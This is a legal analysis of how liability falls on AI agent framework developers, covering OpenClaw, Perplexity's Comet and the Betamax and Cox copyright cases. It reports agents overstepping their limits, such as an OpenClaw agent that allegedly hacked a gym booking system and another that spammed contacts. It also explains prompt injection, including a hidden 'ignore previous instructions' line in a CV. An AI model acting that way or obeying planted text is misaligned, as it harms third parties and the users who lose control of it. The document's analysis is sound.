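# Substantial lawful use and the liability of AI agent framework developers

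## How agent frameworks work and who can be sued

An agent framework is software that lets a language model take actions. On its own, a language model only produces text. The framework connects the model to tools such as an e-mail account, a web browser or a command line, and repeatedly carries out the actions the model chooses. People use the resulting agents to compile research, draft reports, answer customers and test code. Agents can also delete files, message strangers or break into websites, whether or not anyone has told them to.

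When an agent harms someone, the programmer or company that wrote the framework is one of several possible defendants. An obvious defence is that most people use the software lawfully. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar defence in the Betamax case of 1984, holding that Sony was not liable for its customers' copyright infringements merely because it sold them video recorders, which were capable of substantial lawful uses. Unlike a video recorder, an agent built with a framework keeps choosing actions after its user has typed a request, and text written by a stranger can change those choices.

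### OpenClaw

The best-known agent framework is OpenClaw, which anyone may download, run and change for free. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as a weekend project, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. It began as a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Steinberger renamed it repeatedly, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from the project's version history: Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, attributes the change to Moltbot to a trademark complaint from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

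Users of GitHub, the site that hosts the code, can mark a project with a star, and Clawdbot collected 80,000 stars within days in late January. By 15 February Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors, and Li reports that the stars had passed 260,000 by March. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Gregg Cochran calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Stars measure attention and are a poor guide to how many agents are running. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and an open-source foundation took over the project. Version 2.0 followed at the end of August with a simpler setup, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). The simpler setup probably leads more people who aren't programmers to install it.

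The *Case Study* (2026) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) attributes much of OpenClaw's appeal to how much it can do as soon as it is running. Users talk to the agent through ordinary chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. The agent has shell access, so it can give the operating system commands as a person at the keyboard could. It inherits the permissions of the account that installed it, so it can open any file that account can open unless somebody turns on a sandbox (an isolated area for running code). According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, shell commands run by default without a confirmation step, in which the framework would stop and ask a person before the agent acts. The maintainers describe this as an intentional user-experience choice and not, by itself, a vulnerability.

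A skill is an add-on of instructions or code that gives the agent a new ability, such as querying a particular database. Many skills come from ClawHub, a public registry where users submit their own.

According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the software engineer Chris Boyd set up OpenClaw in late January to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. This kind of failure could start with a loosely worded request, a poor choice by the model, or a framework that doesn't limit sending. Each cause points to a different defendant, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the agent's loop works.

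### The agent loop

Suppose a user texts an OpenClaw agent and asks it to read the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. The framework receives the message and assigns it to a session, the record of one conversation. It then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives. According to OpenClaw's *Context*, this consists of a system prompt that the framework rebuilds for each run, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, and any attachments. The system prompt lists the available tools and skills and includes a set of files from the agent's workspace. In a sample printout from the documentation, the system prompt is about 9,600 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), while the user's request may be a dozen words.

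The framework sends this package to the model. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model then returns either a plain-text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. Here the model would return a tool call that names the mail tool and specifies unread messages.

The framework intercepts the request, checks that the parameters have the right form, and runs the tool. The tool returns the e-mails as text, which the framework adds to the context before calling the model again. The model may then output a request to open an attachment or send an answer, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply. The default time limit in OpenClaw's *Agent loop* is 48 hours for each attempt by a model, so one short request can set off a long series of actions that nobody is watching.

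The model never accesses the mailbox directly. It proposes actions and the framework executes them, so the framework's developer can build in a check on each action before it runs. OpenClaw already lets plug-ins inspect and block tool calls this way. The developer also decides what goes into the model's context. These decisions greatly affect how an agent behaves. In *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* ("harness" is another word for a framework), Maarten Grootendorst (2026) put the same model into four open-source frameworks and describes the result as four completely different agents. A framework developer therefore cannot plausibly blame the model for everything an agent does.

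### Instructions and data in one channel

The context has many authors. The framework developer wrote the fixed parts of the system prompt. The person who installed the agent may have edited the workspace files, somebody else wrote the skills, and the user typed the request. The context also includes web pages, e-mails, documents and messages from other agents, whose authors may be strangers. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

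A human assistant would understand that an employer's request is an order and that a letter in the post is something to read. But a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Training can make a model favour its user's wishes over orders in a document, but the model may still follow those orders.

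Prompt injection exploits the gap by placing text in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows the text as if its user had written it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system may do so. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, imagines an e-mail assistant that receives a message telling it to forward mail from the inbox. Specialists call these attacks indirect prompt injection because the attacker never needs access to the agent. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early description of the technique and demonstrated it against real systems, including Microsoft's Bing chat.

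Security engineers disagree about how much experience with older attacks helps against prompt injection. Schneier groups it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. David C thinks this comparison is dangerous because programmers can prevent SQL injection with a technique that stops the database from reading input as a command, whereas prompt injection may never be fully preventable. On this view, designers should limit what a deceived agent can do. If a court accepted it, a claimant would struggle to argue that a framework should be immune to prompt injection, but the developer could hardly claim to be surprised by a successful attack.

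In *Prompt injection*, OpenClaw's maintainers warn that even an agent which only its owner can message is exposed to attack through whatever it reads. The framework puts markers around outside text to flag it as untrusted, and the maintainers advise operators to choose a strong model. They cite a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they add that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten leading defences more than 80 per cent of the time. The maintainers close reports of prompt injection without action if the attack did not also breach an access rule or sandbox.

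OpenClaw's default settings limit who can message the agent, but they do nothing about a hostile e-mail that the agent opens while working. IMDA wrote in May 2026 that OpenClaw often trusted whoever posted in a connected channel. The defaults described in OpenClaw's *Security* are stricter. On most channels, an unknown sender receives a pairing code instead of an answer, and only approved groups can reach the agent. An injected instruction can also be stored in the agent's long-term memory and take effect in a later session, when its origin is hard to trace.

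### The parties

No legal system treats an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue the agent. Li calls agents tools and attributes their actions to their owners. That is a reasonable starting point for an actuary pricing insurance, but it doesn't account for how many people may have contributed to a single action.

| Party | Part in the agent's actions | In the case of OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Supplies the model that chooses the actions | Anthropic or OpenAI, for example |
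| Framework developer | Writes and releases the framework | Steinberger, then the foundation and its contributors |
| Skill author | Writes an add-on that the agent follows or runs | Anyone who submits a skill to ClawHub |
| Operator | Installs and configures the framework and gives it credentials | A private person or a company |
| User | Makes the requests that the agent should carry out | Often the operator |
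| Outside attacker | Plants instructions or malicious code | The sender of a hostile e-mail |
| Injured third party | Suffers harm without having chosen to use the agent | A stranger who receives spam |

One person can have several of these roles. Boyd was operator, user and victim, while the contacts who received his agent's spam were third parties. A skill author may also be the attacker. The security firm Koi, cited by IMDA, counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February 2026. Even the framework developer can be hard to identify when hundreds of volunteers have written the code, the founder has left for another company and a foundation now looks after the project.

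Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a case from Australia in which a user wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His agent allegedly broke into the booking system and gave him a place that belonged to someone else. Willison (2026) identifies the agent as OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6. The user had a lawful aim, and the story involves no outside attacker. The model apparently chose the method and the framework carried it out. Neither the gym nor the person who lost the place had any dealings with the companies concerned.

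### Code and hosted services

A developer can supply a framework as code or run it as a service. OpenClaw is supplied as code that runs on the operator's machine with the operator's credentials. Its developers do not see the conversations and cannot shut down a particular agent. They can publish a correction (OpenClaw had issued over 100 updates by late April 2026), but the operator has to install it. The model provider may well know more than the framework developer about what an agent is doing, because the provider receives the user's messages, files and e-mails as context.

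A developer that hosts its framework runs the loop on its own servers. It does much of the operator's work, can keep logs, and can suspend an account when it receives a complaint. Third parties can also host a framework. In February 2026 the founder of AI.com advertised an easy-to-use, secure version of OpenClaw for people without technical skills, although Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name. Such a host takes on the operator's role, while the framework's developer remains as remote from the user as before. Hosting matters because liability for other people's wrongs often depends on what the defendant knew and what it could have prevented.

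### Three routes to the developer

A claimant can argue that the developer itself committed the wrong, which lawyers call direct liability. This requires treating the agent's act as the developer's own. The argument is easiest against a developer that hosts the agent, since its servers sent the message or entered the booking system. A developer that only published code will answer that somebody else installed the program, gave it a password and told it what to do.

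Secondary liability covers the developer's part in a wrong that somebody else committed. The claimant has to show that a user or an attacker broke the law and that the developer encouraged it, knowingly gave substantial help, or profited from it while able to stop it. The Betamax defence applies to this kind of liability. Agents can make these claims harder to bring than video recorders did, because there may be no other wrongdoer. Boyd, for example, did not intend to spam anyone. If a wrong requires intent or knowledge and no human had either, then nobody committed that wrong and the developer cannot be secondarily liable for it.

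The remaining route is to claim that what the developer supplied was defective. The claimant need not prove that anyone misused the framework, only that its design was unsafe and caused the harm. An obvious example is a default that lets shell commands run without confirmation. Lawful uses are a much weaker defence to this claim, because they don't make an unsafe design safer. The claimant still faces obstacles, including whether free software counts as a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness), at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

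The following sections discuss, in order, who committed the wrongful act, whether the tool's lawful uses protect its developer, whether the developer encouraged or controlled the act, and whether a safer design was available.

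## Deciding whose act it was

The Betamax defence covers only what a seller's customers do. If Sony had taped films in its own offices and sold the tapes, it could not have defended itself by showing that most owners of its recorders used them lawfully. A court therefore has to decide who acted before a tool's lawful uses can matter. If an agent breaks into a booking system and a court treats the break-in as the framework developer's own act, the lawful bookings of a million other users are irrelevant.

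The person who pressed "record" on a Betamax machine chose the programme and made the copy. With an agent, that work is split among the user, the model and the framework, sometimes across machines belonging to three different parties. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, was the first federal appeals court to say whose act it is when an agent is used, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity.

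### How the Comet assistant works

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, which the court called the Assistant. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, which summarises the company's appeal brief, the user must click a tab to switch the Assistant on.

Suppose a user tells the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot or a copy of the page's code and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next operation on the page. The Assistant performs it in the browser, the browser contacts Amazon again, and the cycle repeats. This is an ordinary agent loop in which Perplexity's servers choose the steps and the user's computer carries them out. The opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating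 the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes the Assistant as relying on both "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers".

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store, but Perplexity launched Comet anyway. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Doing so would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and in November 2025 it sued.

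### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which allows both prosecutions and private suits. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded the authorisation it had, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon added a claim under California's equivalent statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

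Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco found the question close but granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she saw strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. The order required Perplexity to keep its agent out of those accounts and delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*.

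The reasoning came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that combined a person's social-network accounts. Users let Power into their Facebook accounts, and one of its promotions sent messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, but Power continued from other addresses. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. It compared Power to somebody who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and whom the bank may turn away despite the friend's permission.

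Like Power in *Power Ventures*, Perplexity had carried on after a warning, so the comparison was natural. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, the court's March order sharply distinguished a user's consent from a platform's authorisation. But that distinction matters only if Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* offered little help on that question because, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out, the court had assumed that Power was the one who entered.

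The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). According to a Stockopedia account of the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the facts could be seen as the user handing Perplexity the key and Perplexity entering Amazon's computers. Tung said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Judge John Hinderaker wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent, and remarked that a 1986 statute was not really designed for the question.

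### The reversal

On 4 August 2026 the panel lifted the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The opinion focused on the word "accesses". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or folder. The panel considered two ways Perplexity might have entered Amazon's system.

One was through its own servers. The court found that only the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers communicated with the Assistant on the user's computer. The court drew on a brief from the digital-rights group EFF, which it said described the system most clearly.

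The other possibility was that Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and the customer was the person using it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court accepted that Perplexity might receive screenshots and issue instructions, but held that these activities alone did not amount to gaining entry.

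Calling the Assistant a tool leaves open whose tool it was, because two parties were directing it. The customer asked for the kettle, and Perplexity's servers chose each operation. The statutory definition that the court quoted makes plain that "whoever" includes companies, so the act could be Perplexity's. The route of the traffic cannot decide the matter alone. A criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's system is the intruder, even though the criminal never connects to the bank directly. Comet's users, by contrast, switched the Assistant on and wanted it to shop for them. The ruling therefore seems to depend on control as well as traffic. EFF also reads it this way, saying the court found that using account data to instruct the Assistant was not the sort of control that would make the access Perplexity's.

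The court had another reason for caution, because the same words in the CFAA govern both criminal and civil cases, and under the rule of lenity judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were an intruder, its customers might be criminals for helping it. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. This is a good argument against Amazon's reading, though the court's own reading makes the customer the only person who accessed anything. Customers who log in to their own accounts can at least reply that Amazon gave them those accounts to use.

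The California claim failed for the same reason, but here the opinion is less convincing. The CDAFA covers a person who accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers sent the browser instructions for what to do next, which in ordinary English caused input to Amazon's machines. The court acknowledged that the California definition was broader, but held that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this person was the user.

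### What the ruling leaves open

The court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims" (claims over civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass). It ruled only on a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win on this record, and did not end the case. WSGR Data Advisor names several theories that remain available, including trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property, here servers) and the federal ban on circumventing technical protection for copyrighted works.

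Contract claims also remain available. The court said in a footnote that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through the terms its users accept. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ Labs persuaded the Ninth Circuit in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not violate the CFAA, but the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray records that the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. If an agent's developer has not accepted the website's terms, however, the direct contract claim is against the user.

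On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says the new complaint relies on contract law and no longer on hacking law. The accusation still matters for the August ruling, which may not fit the facts of the case if Perplexity's servers played a different part from the one the panel described.

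Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, that week. It objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords in secure storage without seeing them. A court that looks for control would probably want to know who holds the password, although that was never the decisive fact in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

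### Who presses the button

An earlier copyright case raised a similar question. The American cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on hard drives in its own facilities instead of on a recorder at home. Television networks and film studios sued Cablevision for making the copies. In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the customers made them, because a customer picked the programme and pressed the button, and Cablevision's system made the recording in response. The court likened the company to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers.

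The decision favours developers who host their software, because the Second Circuit held that the company did not make the copies even though the copying happened on its own equipment. But the court distinguished a command to a machine that obeys automatically from a request to a human employee, who then decides to operate the copier. An agent is somewhere between the two. The user who wanted a place in a sold-out fitness class asked for a result, and the agent allegedly chose hacking as the means. There was no hacking command for the user to give, so it is hard to attribute the hacking to the user.

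A developer can reply that its software is still a machine and that none of its staff chose the method. That reply is stronger if the developer had no part in running the agent than if its servers generated each step. Courts in copyright cases have also not always treated the person who pressed the button as the one who acted. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers, performed the programmes itself, although the subscribers chose what to watch and when. The Court found Aereo too similar to a cable company for its subscribers' choices to change the result.

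The facts of *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) were closer to those of an AI agent. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up seats for popular concerts. In comments appended to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says the facts are still murky. As he understands them, the brokers operated the software, and RMG kept helping by relaying their purchase requests through many internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

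If RMG's customers were the ones using the site, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning Ticketmaster might have had to pursue only them. Goldman raises this possibility, along with the opposite one that Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds. One way to reconcile the cases is to examine what the supplier does after handing over the software, since at some point its help makes it a participant in each act. Goldman calls the line between supplying and participating undefined and currently invisible, and expects any attempt to apply it to lead to inconsistent decisions and high defence costs.

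### Frameworks on the user's machine

The developer of a framework such as OpenClaw, which is installed on the operator's own computer, is in a stronger position than Perplexity was. Perplexity received pictures of the user's screen and chose each step, while OpenClaw's developers receive nothing and make no choices while the agent is running. If the court was right that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers, it is hard to see how the framework's developer could. The model provider is the company most like Perplexity here, because its servers choose each step. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the provider would not be the intruder either, as long as the operator's machine makes the connection.

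Continuing help could weaken the developer's claim that it merely published code, depending on how much the help contributes to an individual forbidden act. General updates and a public registry of skills don't send specific requests to websites, so a court would probably treat them as part of supplying the tool. A relay service that helped agents get past blocks would be much closer to what Goldman describes RMG as doing.

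All this protects the developer only against direct liability. Claims for aiding and abetting or for a careless design remain possible.

### Frameworks on the developer's servers

When a developer hosts the whole agent, the browser may also run on the developer's servers. It then logs in with the user's password and contacts Amazon directly, so the Ninth Circuit's finding about the route of the traffic no longer helps the developer. Ropes & Gray warns that a system that bypasses the user's device when communicating with the outside site may be treated differently, and WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid such direct connections.

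*Power Ventures* becomes much more dangerous for this developer. The panel distinguished the case, but it remains in force. Once a website has told the host to stay out, the host cannot safely rely on its users' consent. The safest remaining argument is the one from *Cablevision*, that a customer can be the person who acts even when the company owns the equipment. It should work best for a command the customer spelled out, such as "order this kettle", and much less well when the method came from the host's software. But *Cablevision* is a copyright decision from another circuit, and a court hearing a hacking claim in California need not follow it.

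Under this distinction, two companies could offer the same shopping agent, with the same model choosing the same clicks and the same control over its choices, yet only the company whose browser runs in its own data centre would be exposed under the CFAA. Engineers can tell in advance how the rule applies to their design, but it is a poor measure of responsibility, and a court deciding a tort claim would have little reason to adopt it.

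### Acts that a stranger's text prompts

Suppose that the user asks an agent on her laptop to compare prices, and one seller's page contains a hidden instruction to open her employer's payroll system and send the records to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction. Her machine made the connection and she had started the agent, so the facts that led the Ninth Circuit to attribute the access to the user in *Amazon v. Perplexity* also support attributing this access to her. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and she did not intend to enter the payroll system.

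If the agent is a tool, the better answer is that the stranger used it. The stranger is like the criminal with the hijacked laptop, who is the intruder even though someone else's machine made the connection. The framework developer didn't want the intrusion or know about it, so it would not have committed this wrong itself, wherever the agent ran. EFF could treat questions about an AI's intent as irrelevant to the Amazon case because a user wanted every purchase. Those questions are harder to avoid when the agent does something its user never wanted.

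The answer does not help the employer much if nobody can find the stranger. The employer's practical claim is then a tort claim that the developer, or whoever configured the agent, carelessly let a web page direct the agent. The Ninth Circuit left that claim undecided. The user may also face a contract claim from a website whose terms the agent broke, because breach of contract does not usually depend on intent.

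### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants in civil suits from asserting that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The section, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

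The section preserves every other affirmative defence (a reason why a defendant should not be liable even if the plaintiff's allegations are true). It specifically allows the defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault (share of the blame) of another person or entity. According to the legislative analysis in California Legislature's *AB 316*, an amendment of 2 September 2025 clarified how the bill would affect such defences and evidence.

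The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted, and adds that accountability shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the system. This second claim goes further than the text, which removes one defense but makes nobody liable. The plaintiff still has to prove a wrong. Perplexity's successful argument is also still available under the new section. Perplexity argued that the user had acted, not that the Assistant had acted alone, and a defendant can still point to another person.

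Foreseeability may partly restore the forbidden defence. A developer cannot plead that the model decided on its own to hack a booking system, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have expected the hack. The plaintiff can then respond with evidence of what the developer knew. OpenClaw's maintainers, for instance, would have to explain their own published warnings about prompt injection.

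Whether the section covers a framework supplied without a model depends on how it defines artificial intelligence. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines it as an engineered or machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that can infer from its input what outputs to produce, where those outputs can affect the physical world or a virtual one. A framework makes no such inferences until somebody connects a model, so a developer could argue that it has developed software but not artificial intelligence.

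But the definition refers to a system, and the working agent consists of the framework and the model. A plaintiff could argue that the framework developer helped develop the system, or that connecting a model to tools modifies it. This seems the better reading, because the lawmakers were concerned with AI that causes harm, and the framework gives a model the means to cause it. The developer's best counter-argument is that the operator put the system together. The operator, at least, has clearly "used" artificial intelligence.

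### When the developer runs the agents

The arguments about users and operators largely do not apply when the developer runs the agents for its own purposes. Two suits against OpenAI concern a breach of Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued in September 2026, and California sued in November. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it cannot make Perplexity's argument that a customer used the tool. If section 1714.46 applies, OpenAI also cannot argue in its defense that the agents acted autonomously, though it could still contest causation and foreseeability. A judgment against OpenAI would therefore show little about the liability of a developer whose framework strangers download and run.

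## The substantial lawful use test in copyright

If a stranger downloads a framework and has an agent copy films or books illegally, a copyright owner suing the developer will usually have to rely on secondary liability, where the Betamax defence applies. In March 2026 the Supreme Court applied that defence to an internet provider that kept serving customers whom record labels had reported as pirates. Six weeks later, a federal judge in California examined a few scripts inside a software framework, declining to judge the framework as a whole.

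### The Betamax case

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over its Betamax video recorder. They wanted damages, a share of Sony's profits and an order against making and marketing the machine, but sought nothing from the people who taped their programmes. The Betamax had its own tuner, so it could record one channel while the household watched another, and a timer, so it could record while nobody was at home. Surveys of several hundred owners in 1978 found that most used it mainly for time-shifting, which means recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. Many owners also kept libraries of tapes.

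The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, but courts had long imposed such liability in some cases. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Sony's only contact with its customers came when it sold them video recorders. The studios' claim therefore had to rest on Sony having sold the recorders when it should have known that some buyers would infringe. The Court found no copyright precedent for liability on that basis and turned to patent law.

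Under section 271(c) of the patent statute, a company can be liable for selling a component of somebody else's patented invention. The seller must know that the component is especially made or adapted for infringement, and the component must not be a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". A company may therefore be liable for selling a part that fits only the patented machine, but not for selling ordinary screws that some buyers use to build it, because otherwise the patent owner could control the trade in screws.

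The Court saw the same danger in the studios' claim. Universal and Disney owned well below 10 per cent of television programming, but a victory would have given them power over a machine that people also used to record everything else. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use the product for legitimate purposes. He added that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

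The law professor Tyler Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that Stevens worded the standard three ways in three consecutive sentences, and that none of the wordings matches the patent statute. The first required the product to be widely used for legitimate purposes, the second to be capable of substantial noninfringing uses, and the third to be capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses. A seller can prove wide use only with evidence of what customers do, but a product may be capable of a use before anyone has used it that way.

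Time-shifting passed the test on two grounds. Many copyright owners did not object to it, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers. Because the studios had not shown any likely harm, the Court also held that recording at home without the owner's consent was fair use, a category of copying that the Copyright Act permits. The vote was five to four. Ochoa recounts that the Justices had first voted five to four against Sony, and that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor then reconsidered.

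### Why no percentage was ever fixed

Stevens declined to define how much lawful use is enough. In 2005 the film studios, in their suit against the file-sharing software distributor Grokster, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hold that a product fails the test if people use it "principally" for infringement. The Court refused to quantify the rule and decided against Grokster because evidence showed it had encouraged infringement. Six of the nine Justices still took a position on Grokster's lawful uses, and they split three to three.

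Justice Stephen Breyer (2005), joined by Stevens and O'Connor in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, thought the software passed the test. Breyer calculated that about 9 per cent of Betamax recordings had been of programmes whose owners had told the court they did not object to the recording. In *Grokster*, the studios' own expert classed 75 per cent of the available files as infringing and another 15 per cent as probably infringing, which left about 10 per cent. Breyer conceded that 10 per cent might be too little if lawful use could never grow. He read the word "capable" in the test as requiring a plausible prospect of more lawful use, and he saw that prospect in public-domain books, research data and licensed music.

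Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two other Justices, found the evidence of lawful use mostly anecdotal and sometimes second-hand. She thought even a large number of lawful copies might be insubstantial compared with the total. She also criticized the lower courts for confusing the uses of Grokster's product with those of file-sharing technology in general.

Breyer's comparison is weaker than the two similar figures suggest. The 9 per cent was a share of the recordings people made, while the 10 per cent was a share of the files on offer, which reveals little about what people downloaded. The 9 per cent figure also leaves out time-shifting without consent, which the Court held was lawful too, so the true lawful share in *Sony* was probably far higher. Breyer answered that the recordings made with consent had been enough by themselves to meet the test.

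### Cox v. Sony Music

In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record labels sent Cox, an American internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement that identified subscribers' connections by their internet addresses. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings and ended with termination. According to Ochoa, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement during those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

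The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it kept serving people it knew were infringers. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. All nine Justices thought Cox should win, and seven of them joined the opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

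Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses. Cox had discouraged infringement with its warnings and suspensions, and people use internet access for many things besides infringement.

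*Cox* makes the Betamax test much more powerful. In *Grokster*, the Court had said the test stops judges from presuming that a seller intends infringement merely because it distributes a product with lawful uses. Copyright owners could still try to prove fault in other ways. After *Cox*, a provider whose service has substantial lawful uses is safe from a contributory claim unless it induced the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that owners will find it harder to win against companies whose tools some people use to infringe, and gives generative AI as one example.

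Since 1971, appeals courts had held defendants liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas rejected that rule. He relied on a 1911 decision about an unlicensed film of *Ben Hur*, in which the Court had said that a seller is not liable merely for knowing of a buyer's unlawful plans and being indifferent to them. He also cited *Grokster* for the point that merely failing to prevent infringement does not prove intent.

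Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which buyers would infringe, while Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and received reports about particular accounts. This is a good reason not to treat the two companies' knowledge as the same, but it doesn't show that Cox wanted its subscribers to infringe, and liability under the majority's rule depends on that.

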